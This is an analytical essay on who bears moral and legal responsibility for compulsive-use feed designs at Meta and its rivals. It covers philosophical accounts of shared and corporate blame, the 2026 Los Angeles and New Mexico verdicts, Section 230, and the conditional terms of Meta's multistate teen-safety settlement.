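Thompson calls the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for what a large organisation does "the problem of many hands". Sometimes each contribution is too small to matter by itself. In Glover's best-known example, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) lists among the paper's key points, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each clearly harms one villager. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's share of the harm even when nobody could perceive it.

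Changes to a feed can add up in the same way. If a hundred engineers each make a change that adds six seconds to a user's day, the user loses ten minutes a day, although no user would notice any one of the changes. The engineers have less excuse than the bandits for thinking their own contribution is nothing, because an A/B test on millions of people can detect a six-second increase.

Even so, Thompson accepts that the total harm may exceed what we can fairly blame on the individuals involved. He suggests looking at who could have redesigned the process and failed to. Meta, for example, didn't test its hurried changes to Reels in combination. Thompson thinks the executives in charge can be blamed even if they didn't foresee which protections would suffer, because they should have known that people under pressure to finish quickly tend to neglect safety.

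He also wants organisations to appoint named overseers to find such defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. The overseers would have to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information comes from colleagues they have befriended.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that Thompson and others are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. They have since distinguished cases in which nobody is responsible from cases of "fragmented responsibility", in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Reels looks like a case of fragmented responsibility. The teams that weakened particular protections are responsible for those changes, and whoever could have ordered a combined test is responsible for not ordering one.

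### Whether the company itself can be to blame

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a company can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. Suppose three executives will launch a feature only if it is lawful, users want it, and it is safe enough for teenagers. They vote on each question separately.

| | Lawful? | Wanted? | Safe enough? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
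| First executive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second executive | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes, by the company's rule** |

The company launches a feature that all three executives think it shouldn't launch. Each can truthfully say they voted honestly on every question. Pettit holds that a company is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can form a judgement about it, and can act on that judgement. If companies couldn't be held responsible, people could avoid responsibility by organising themselves so that none of them ever made the whole decision.

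A serious objection to Pettit's argument is that somebody chose the voting rule, and any of the three executives could have objected when they saw the result. The example also fits Meta poorly, because Zuckerberg can overrule everyone else, as he did on cosmetic-surgery filters. Thompson adds that we can fine a company without deciding whether it is a moral agent, and that individuals will bear the cost either way. Pettit's argument is therefore most useful for harms like those from the untested combination of Reels changes, where blaming individuals leaves some of the responsibility unassigned.

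### What competitors owe

Iris Marion Young's account applies to people whom it would be unfair to blame. She argues that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. Those with more power to change the structure bear more of it. On this view, advertisers, investors and engineers have some responsibility for changing harmful feeds. Users may have some too, since Young thinks even victims can share it.

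Young offers this approach partly because people who feel accused tend to make excuses or blame others. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model leads us to downplay culpability, giving the example of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. An executive who personally refused a safeguard might likewise prefer to talk about everyone's shared responsibility. Young still assigns ordinary blame to people who directly do wrong. But she leaves open how much each participant must do, so a company could claim to have done its part by joining an industry working group.

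Heath's standard applies more directly to competitors. He compares business to sport, where players may do things to their opponents that would be rude or unkind elsewhere, because the contest benefits other people. Training and steroids both force rivals to keep up, but training usually improves athletes' health and steroids damage it. Companies may take each other's customers by lowering prices or improving products, but not by exploiting market failures, such as customers' ignorance of a defect or costs that fall on outsiders. A rival's cheating does not entitle a company to cheat, even if the company will lose by refusing.

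This standard would allow Meta to copy TikTok's better recommendations, but not to keep users by hiding known risks from them. Compulsive use is harder to classify, because someone who keeps scrolling despite knowing that an app is bad for them isn't missing any information.

Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that Heath's approach is either too demanding or too lenient in real markets, where market failures are widespread. If managers may make only the bargains that an efficient market would produce, they need information that nobody has. If they only have to make deals that benefit both sides, the standard is so low that a platform could meet it by pointing to how much money users demand to give up the app. Endörfer and Larue propose instead that companies avoid exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This rule is more workable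 for feeds, and it makes a company's own research on users central to judging the company's conduct.

### The founder, the manager, the engineer and the company

A founder who sets the targets usually has the weakest excuse. Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore investors, and he could have approved a narrower safeguard, such as a filter ban for teenagers alone. Staff had told him about the risks before he rejected the ban and set the condition that stopped Stepanov's proposal. His doubts about the evidence on filters are a partial defence, but they would be a stronger one if he had asked for a study before allowing the filters back. He is much less to blame for the unforeseen early effects of the 2018 formula.

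Managers have less power than executives, and those who reject a safety proposal may expect executives to reverse any other decision. But they can still pass the proposal on with an honest estimate of its benefits and drawbacks. Vishal Shah supported the filter ban even though he expected it to affect Instagram's usage. A manager who instead weakens a proposal so much that executives never see the real choice has effectively made the decision for them, and deserves more of the blame.

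An engineer running a test may know only that replies rose by 2%. If nobody has told them which posts benefited, they deserve little blame for the result. They deserve more if they saw that the extra replies were abuse and left this out of their report. An engineer who couldn't afford to quit may still have had a reasonable alternative, such as asking for a longer test or putting a concern in writing.

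The company can do things that none of these people can do alone, such as combining what different teams have learned, compensating people it has harmed, and keeping a safeguard in place after the staff who proposed it have left. But the company's responsibility doesn't cancel that of its staff. Blaming only the company would ignore the difference between the engineer who objected and the manager who buried the objection.

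### Companies that say they cannot act alone

A company that can't hold back alone without losing out to competitors can still ask for a rule that binds everyone. Young notes that governments often justify labour standards on the grounds that a common minimum protects decent employers from less scrupulous competitors. Heath points out that antitrust law widely prohibits companies from agreeing to compete less, so a public rule may be the only safe option.

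A company's lobbying is a good test of its claim that competition forces it to keep a harmful design. If the claim is true, the company should welcome a well-made rule that applies equally to its rivals. If it opposes every such rule, it probably prefers the profits from the design, and it is helping to maintain the pressure it cites as an excuse.

The test can mislead in both directions. A company might oppose a particular rule for a good reason, for instance that age checks would require it to collect children's identity documents, though it should then propose something better. It might also support a rule because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. Making the stricter teen protections in Meta's settlement depend on its rivals would suit both a company that is afraid to act alone and one that hopes those rivals are never bound. If Meta now campaigns for rules that would bind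 them, its excuse for waiting will be much more credible.

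## Legal liability of companies and executives

Competitive pressure isn't usually a legal defence for a company, though it may soften a moral judgement. Liability for feeds depends mostly on whether a design was unreasonably dangerous or a statement was misleading. Rivals' behaviour can still matter as evidence, but how much depends on the claim, because only some claims require proof of what people at the company knew.

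| Claim | What the company must have known | Does it help that rivals did the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective design | Nothing | A little, as evidence that no safer design was practical |
| Negligence | What a reasonable company would have known | Somewhat, as evidence of reasonable care |
| Failure to warn | A risk it knew or should have known about | Very little |
| Consumer deception | In some states, that its statement was misleading | No |
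| Punitive damages | Usually, a serious risk that it consciously ignored | Sometimes, as evidence of good faith |

### What rivals' behaviour can prove

Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, however careful it was. Courts often weigh a design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer alternative was practical. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a man whose pickup truck had left the road argued that Toyota should have made electronic stability control standard, and Toyota answered that none of its rivals did so on comparable trucks. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could hear such evidence if it helped show whether the design balanced risks and benefits sensibly, but that following the industry was not a defence in itself.

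Evidence such as Douyin's time limit for young children could easily help the plaintiff in a case about feeds, because it suggests that a firm limit on TikTok was practical too.

Judges disagree about whether a feed is a product. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases against social media companies, threw out the strict liability claims in 2023 and let negligence claims continue. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each feature separately and treated some, such as parental controls, as products.

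Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, so common practice carries weight. The leading case on its limits is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held the tugs' owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting an available safeguard.

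In 1947, Hand reduced negligence to a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of injury without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Competition makes the burden of a precaution, B in the Hand formula, harder to define. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard would cost a company $10 million a year in revenue, $7 million of which would go to rivals, and would spare its users $6 million of expected harm. The company would lose more than its users gained, so a court that counted only the company's loss would not call the omission of the safeguard negligent. A court that also counted the rivals' gain would put the net cost at $3 million, which is less than the harm avoided, and would call the omission negligent.

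The company has a better reply if users who leave are harmed elsewhere. If they suffered $4 million of harm on other apps, the safeguard would prevent only $2 million of harm in total, less than it costs. Juries rarely make this calculation, but a defendant would still help its case more by showing where its users would go than by showing that every other company made the same choice.

A company has less excuse for failing to warn users than for a harmful design, because it can add a warning without changing the feed. It may lose users by warning them, but only those who had stayed because they didn't know the risk. A company also can't defend deception by showing that its rivals do the same, since a false statement is still false when several companies make it.

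Punitive damages depend most on the defendant's state of mind. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the misconduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. Punitive damages are the closest legal equivalent of the individual-choice explanation, because a plaintiff can't win them by showing only that the market or the business model produced a harmful design.

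### The Los Angeles verdict

Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 in the first personal injury case to reach a jury. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M. or Kaley, alleged that Instagram and YouTube were negligent in designing and running their services and in failing to warn her of the danger. According to *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, she said she had been diagnosed with anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia and had suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

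Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than particular posts. Over about a month, they used internal documents to argue that executives had discussed the addictive effects of their products on children. According to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is complex and that nobody can link it to a single app. But the jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, not that the apps were the only or main cause.

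On 25 March, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that it was. MLex, a legal news service, reported that the vote was ten to two, according to the plaintiff's lawyers. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and split both parts of the award in the same proportions.

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
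|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| **Total** | **$4.2 million** | **$1.8 million** | **$6 million** |

The *Verdict Form* required jurors to divide 100% of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube. It had no line for TikTok, Snap or anything else in the plaintiff's life, so Meta's 70% is not its share of everything that harmed her.

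The jury found Meta and Google negligent. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) described the verdict as the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products, which matches the argument of the plaintiff's lawyers but not the legal finding. Because the claim was negligence, the companies had room to argue that they had behaved as reasonable companies do. The jury wasn't persuaded, although both companies used many of the same features.

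The jury also answered "yes" for each company when asked whether it had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. This is the most direct support any court has given to the individual-choice explanation in a case about compulsive use. But the verdict form combined all three kinds of misconduct in one question, and the jurors didn't have to say which decision or executive they had in mind. They might have been thinking of a veto, of years of ignored research, or of what the companies told parents.

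Meta and YouTube asked the judge for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. She refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July.

The cases that followed have not produced a second verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other apps at around nine. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with one plaintiff days before jury selection and with the other plaintiff two days after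 selection began. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

Courts chose these as test cases so the verdicts would help both sides value thousands of similar claims. Only one verdict has been reached, with two dissents, and it is under appeal, so nobody yet knows whether K.G.M.'s $6 million award was typical.

### The New Mexico child-safety case

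New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children, including sexual exploitation. The case had two stages, with different rules about what Meta had to know to be held liable.

A jury heard the consumer deception claims first. In March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, it found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. The jurors based that number on an estimate of how many people under 18 would not have used Meta's platforms if they had been properly told of the risks. They imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million.

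Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's public nuisance claim without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole community, such as the right to clean air. New Mexico's public nuisance statute applies only to someone who creates the nuisance knowingly, but the older common-law version does not require knowledge. Biedscheid found Meta liable under both in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out in an analysis that his finding about Meta's knowledge was therefore not essential to the result.

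Meta had compared itself to a factory that may have to stop polluting but shouldn't have to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, with the platforms as the factory and the harm to children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Unlike the jury's penalty, this money is meant to repair existing harm.

Biedscheid found that more American teenagers used YouTube and TikTok daily than used Instagram, and that Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a child's intimate images. He still held Meta liable because, under the reasoning of a California case about lead paint makers, a company that substantially contributes to a nuisance is liable even if others contribute too. But he reduced the fund to reflect Meta's share of the market, and he allowed for five years of spending instead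 of the fifteen the state had requested.

Competition had even more influence on what he ordered Meta to change. He found that infinite scroll and autoplay contributed to compulsive use but declined to order changes to them, partly because changing them only on Meta's platforms might do the company unreasonable competitive damage. He also rejected stricter age checks for younger users, predicting that they would "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms". Instead, he mostly required Meta to keep or extend measures it had proposed itself. He was firmer about sexual exploitation, and barred Meta from recommending the accounts of New Mexico users under 18 to adults they weren't connected to.

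Those decisions fit the competition explanation reasonably well but don't establish it. Biedscheid expected users to move elsewhere if Meta's platforms became harder to join, which is plausible, but he had much less evidence of how many would leave because autoplay was off. According to the findings, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could give more weight to wellbeing and measure value over longer periods. His testimony helps show that safer ranking was possible, but not what Meta would have lost by adopting it.

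The weakest part of the judgment is probably its account of causation. Biedscheid accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. The estimate came largely from a survey, adjusted for other influences it recorded. Children who are already unhappy may use social media more, and a survey can't easily rule that out. Meta's experts testified that existing studies don't definitively show that social media harms mental health, but Biedscheid thought their approach excluded too much relevant evidence.

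In a different New Mexico case, a judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay a much larger penalty of $25 billion. A jury had found that the company misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. The judgment isn't evidence about the legal risk of designing a feed that harms teenagers.

### Separating a feed's design from its content

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits all these claims. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Someone libeled in a Facebook post therefore generally can't sue Facebook, though they could sue a newspaper that printed the same statement in a reader's letter.

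Recommendations are a hard case for liability because the company didn't write the posts but did decide to show them. Many courts ask which duty the company allegedly broke. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose children died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the lawsuit continue because Snap's alleged duty was to design a reasonably safe product, which it could have done without editing anyone's posts.

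Ranking is harder to separate from publishing. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court let a claim proceed over the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom TikTok had recommended a video of a choking challenge. It reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't cover. A third appeals court took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit over Facebook's alleged part in radicalising the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them.

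The reasoning in *Anderson* could also hurt plaintiffs, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and order posts according to their own standards, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to user behavior are protected. A company that says its algorithm simply gives people what they click on may therefore weaken its claim that the feed is its own expression. Real feeds usually combine user behavior with the company's standards, since they predict clicks and also demote some lawful content.

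In the federal cases, Gonzalez Rogers assessed each feature separately. She ruled in 2023 that Section 230 protected the companies from claims about endless feeds and engagement-based recommendations, but not from claims about weak parental controls, appearance-altering filters or obstacles to deleting an account. In her later order on the states' claims, published by FindLaw, she again found that Section 230 protected most of the allegedly unfair features. But she allowed claims that Meta had deceived the public or failed to warn of known risks of addiction, regardless of which features created those risks.

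State courts have been more willing to hear claims about the features themselves. A briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice explains that the state deliberately sued Meta over how it designed its products, not as a publisher. Biedscheid accepted this approach, and Kuhl let K.G.M.'s design claims go to the jury. Meta tried to take the disagreement to a federal appeals court early, but the court said it lacked jurisdiction at that stage, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The states settled in August, before any appeal could resolve the question in their case.

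Critics think the distinction between a platform's design and the content it publishes fails. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it. Masnick concludes that the features do harm only through the content, so suing over the features amounts to suing over the content. He also quotes law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publication "illusory". Every forum and search engine has to put things in some order, and Masnick fears that small websites will be unable to afford the resulting lawsuits.

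The paint example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but design may be necessary too. A teenager watching the same appealing videos may get to sleep earlier if the app stops after twenty. An experiment could test this by keeping the videos the same and changing only the stopping point. If sleep improves, the design made a difference.

Goldman's objection is much stronger against claims about ranking. A company can turn off notifications at night without considering what any post says, but it can't recommend less material about extreme dieting without judging content. This difficulty arose in the New Mexico case, where Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for its features, but cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons not to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, because those features directly affect how content appears. Lawsuits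 may therefore change notifications, filters and age checks well before they change the ranking formula.

### Claims against executives

Families in about 25 of the federal cases also sued Zuckerberg personally, alleging that he had concealed the risks to children. In April 2024, Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected their argument that his fame and superior knowledge gave him a personal duty to inform the public. She dismissed an amended version of the claims that November, holding that his control of the company's activities wasn't enough to make him personally liable without specific facts about what he did to conceal the risks. A New Mexico judge also dropped him from that state's child-safety case in 2024.

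These rulings leave in place the usual American rule that an officer who personally directs or takes part in a wrongful act can be liable for it, even when acting for the company. The federal claims were about concealment. A claim about a specific decision, such as refusing to ban cosmetic-surgery filters, might have had a better chance, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the filters injured them. Plaintiffs also have little financial reason to sue executives, because Meta can pay any likely award itself.

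Shareholders can sue executives too, though mainly for harming the company. Meta is incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor serious legal risks. Under the *Caremark* line of cases, which began in 1996, they breach this duty if they set up no reporting system or consciously ignore warnings from the one they have. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. A lower court extended the duty to officers in 2023, in a case about McDonald's.

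Meta's internal research could count as a warning to its directors, but shareholder claims that directors ignored such warnings are hard to win. Bad judgement isn't enough, and the directors' duty mainly concerns preventing the company from breaking the law, rather than preventing harm from lawful products. The recent verdicts may make such claims easier, because a board that now ignores evidence of compulsive use is also ignoring a known legal risk. In 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors and officers settled a shareholder suit of this kind, over privacy failures, for $190 million on the second day of trial. The money in such cases goes to the company, not to its users.

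Delaware law also does little to discourage businesses from harming outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), an investor argued that Meta's directors should consider how its conduct affected the other companies in a typical shareholder's portfolio. The court dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to investors in their own company. If Meta's board accepted lower profits to protect teenagers, it could usually defend the decision as good for the company in the long run, but Delaware law doesn't require it to give up profits for society's benefit.

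Some European laws expose managers to prosecution more directly. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. That manager commits a crime by failing to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the company complies, and can go to prison for up to two years. A company also commits an offence if it defies certain Ofcom decisions about protecting children, and its officers are guilty too if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect. Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022, which British legislators cited as a model, similarly allows managers to be prosecuted when a company ignores a notice to end a breach.

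Neither law makes it a crime to choose a harmful feed design. Managers risk criminal liability only after a regulator has made a demand, so pointing out that rivals did the same would not be a defense. In February 2026, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced plans to go further by holding executives criminally liable for failing to remove illegal content and making it a crime to manipulate algorithms to amplify such content. The second measure would cover ranking decisions directly, but only for material that is already illegal, which excludes most of what keeps teenagers scrolling.

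Criminal penalties could matter most for someone like Zuckerberg, whom shareholders can't remove and whose company can absorb large fines. These penalties might also lead managers to avoid writing down what they know, or to send a less powerful colleague to answer the regulator.

### When liability changes a market

A single award is trivial for companies of this size. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award equals less than forty minutes' profit. The $942 million total in the New Mexico child-safety case equals less than six days' profit, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's share price fell by less than half a per cent after the August ruling. But if 3,000 plaintiffs each won the same award as K.G.M., Meta would owe $12.6 billion, about a fifth of a year's profit.

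Even large legal payouts may not make feeds safer. If a company expects to pay for past harm whatever it does now, those payments give it no reason to change its design. Liability gives companies a financial reason to design safer feeds only if doing so reduces future claims, and they can't be sure it will while courts disagree about which features can make them liable.

The effect of liability also depends on whether competitors expect to pay damages. In the earlier example of two platforms, each company gets 5 hours a day from a typical user when both choose engaging feeds. Suppose company A now expects an engaging feed to cost it damages worth 4 of those hours, while B expects to pay nothing. A switches to a restrained feed and falls to 2 hours, while B rises to 7. The user now spends 7 hours a day on engaging feeds instead of 10, but B has no reason to change its feed. If both companies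 expect to pay the same damages for an engaging feed, both switch, and the user spends 8 hours a day on restrained feeds.

The Los Angeles litigation is closer to the second case than New Mexico's is, because the plaintiffs sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap together. All four have paid to settle at least some of these claims, so they presumably expect more claims. A new app with few assets might not be deterred, since plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to sue a company that can't pay. It could copy the features the larger companies had given up and attract teenagers for several years before it was worth suing.

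## Rules and settlements that bind rival platforms together

If competition forces companies to adopt harmful designs, a limit on one company should mostly send its users to rivals, while the same limit on all of them should work. Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states includes some limits that apply regardless of what its rivals do, and stricter ones that take effect only once its rivals face the same limits.

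The states sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young people and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed on 26 August, describes more than two years of settlement talks. The court entered the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land. A consent judgment is a court order whose terms the parties negotiated. The company admitted no wrongdoing, but the court can now enforce Meta's promises.

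### What Meta must do alone

Meta (2026) announced a two-hour daily limit for under-18s in the participating states, counted across Facebook and Instagram together, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. By default, the apps will also shut them out between midnight and 6 a.m. and mute most notifications between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Meta will hide like counts on everyone's posts by default and block filters that imitate extreme make-up and cosmetic surgery. Meta must also respond within six hours when teenagers report harmful content through a new tool, according to IAPP.

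These protections depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager, because a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets no time limit. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta has a year to start telling under-13s, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will jointly choose an independent auditor, who will check compliance every year for five years. The auditor can examine raw data and internal messages and question staff. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that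 the full reports will apparently stay confidential, so parents won't be able to check the data. Most of the duties last ten years, which leaves five years without an annual audit.

The settlement doesn't change the basic design of the feed. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that it doesn't address infinite scroll. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised and turn off autoplay, but the recommender system stays on unless they or their parents change the settings. Few probably will, given that fewer than 1% of users hid like counts when Instagram made that optional.

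EPIC, a privacy group, calls the commitments an improvement. But it says most of them follow duties a growing number of states already impose by law, and many overlap with what Meta says its Teen Accounts already do. If so, Meta gave up less in the first phase than it seems from the list. Its main concession was probably to make the time limit and night block hard for teenagers to remove.

### What waits for the rivals

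Under the settlement, Meta faces stricter duties (the Phase II obligations) once Snap, TikTok and YouTube (the Core Industry Members) are under "substantively equivalent obligations".

| Term | First phase | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both | Five years | Ten years |

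The longer night block is clearly stricter, but the new daily limit is stricter only for some teenagers. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose up to an hour a day, while one who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook could carry on as before. The Instagram-only case matters more, because Meta has struggled to keep teenagers on Instagram.

Part of the money is also conditional. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed. The states get the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. Half of that sum depends on each company. Meta says each company would pay an amount matching the conditional share, but Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, describes a single matching amount that the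 two would split. Bansal and Hendrix say the money also depends on Snap, but Meta's announcement doesn't include Snap in the condition.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a lower total than Meta's and counts 51 attorneys general, while Meta counts 52. Both differences arise because Meta includes Texas's separate $1 billion agreement, as does the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Without Texas, the guaranteed part is about $12 billion and the conditional part about $5 billion.

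### "I will if they will"

A conditional promise can get two rivals out of a trap that neither could leave alone. In the earlier two-platform example, each platform gets 3.5 hours' worth of value per user when both run engaging feeds, and 4 when both are restrained. If only one runs an engaging feed, it gets 5.5 and the other gets 2.

If company A promises restraint unconditionally, B does better by staying engaging, because it gets 5.5 instead of 4, and A has made itself easier to exploit. If A instead promises restraint only on the condition that B is legally bound to it too, B gets 4 by accepting and 3.5 by refusing, because both companies then stay engaging. The conditional promise therefore gives B a reason to accept restraint, and A risks nothing by making it.

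Meta's settlement differs from this in two ways. Part of Meta's restraint is unconditional, so its rivals get some of the benefit without doing anything. The conditional part takes full effect only if they pay. In the example, B gains only 0.5 by accepting, so it would refuse if the payment were worth more than that. YouTube and TikTok are therefore unlikely to accept Meta's offer unless they expect to lose in court if they refuse.

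The conditions don't prove that Meta fears its rivals. The American Enterprise Institute observes that matching changes by Google and TikTok would reduce the competitive disadvantage Meta might suffer as the only major platform with these limits. But Meta also pays $5.3 billion more if they join. It may think a common rule is worth the money, or it may have expected never to pay. The sum is too small to show which, since spread over a decade it comes to about a third of one per cent of Meta's 2024 advertising revenue each year.

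Meta's accounts give no sign that it thought the conditional payments were likely, though this is weak evidence. American companies generally have to record a legal loss once it is probable and they can estimate it. Meta expected to record about $10 billion, which is less than even the guaranteed payments, but it may have set some money aside earlier.

The conditions also don't show that Meta couldn't have afforded to adopt the stricter limits alone. A company would prefer its rivals to adopt the same limits whether it stood to lose 1% of its revenue or 20%.

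### Where restricted teenagers go

On the day of the settlement, Meta published *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026), which urged both companies to join it. Meta argued in its announcement that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told Fortune (2026) that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us".

Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and two colleagues tested part of this argument in a research letter that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published on 25 November. They took records of teenagers' app use from a large American study of child development and calculated what the settlement's rules would have blocked. Meta's apps made up only 19.7% of the teenagers' time on the five major platforms. Spangler reports the other results:

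| | Rules on Meta's apps only | Rules on all five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers whom the two-hour limit would affect | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Time it would block on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users whom the midnight block would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Time it would block on late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| School-hours notifications it would mute | 14 | 37 |

Hale concludes that the settlement won't have its full effect unless the other platforms agree to the same changes. The figures support that, but they don't show that restricted teenagers move to other platforms, because the researchers applied the rules to past behaviour, when nobody had faced a limit. Meta's limit has little effect in these figures mainly because the teenagers spent most of their time outside Meta's apps. Hale calls the results an "outer limit", and the actual effect may be smaller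 because some parents will turn the time limit off.

The larger numbers also seem to be based on a rule that nobody has agreed to. The limit that affects 63.1% of teenagers appears to be two hours across all five platforms, while Phase II allows an hour on each app. A hypothetical teenager might spend 100 minutes a day on TikTok, 90 on YouTube, 70 on Instagram and 20 on Snapchat, and not switch apps when a limit takes effect.

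| Rule | Minutes blocked | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours across Meta's apps | 0 | 280 |
| One hour on each app | 80 | 200 |
| Two hours across all apps | 160 | 120 |

Even if every rival joined, this teenager could still spend more than three hours a day on the four apps. Limits on each app may still have an advantage over a limit on total time, because in Ichihashi and Kim's model they stop companies from competing for a larger share of the permitted time.

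The best measurements of switching between apps come from adults. In the payment experiment from Meta's antitrust trial, about 32% of the time that people cut from Instagram went to YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. If teenagers behaved the same way, about 18 of the 58 minutes that the limit blocks on a heavy day would move to those apps. Teenagers may well switch more, since they doubled their time on Instagram when TikTok went offline in January 2025. Still, Meta's claim that they "simply move" is too strong. Restraint by one company would probably achieve a good deal, though less than a common rule.

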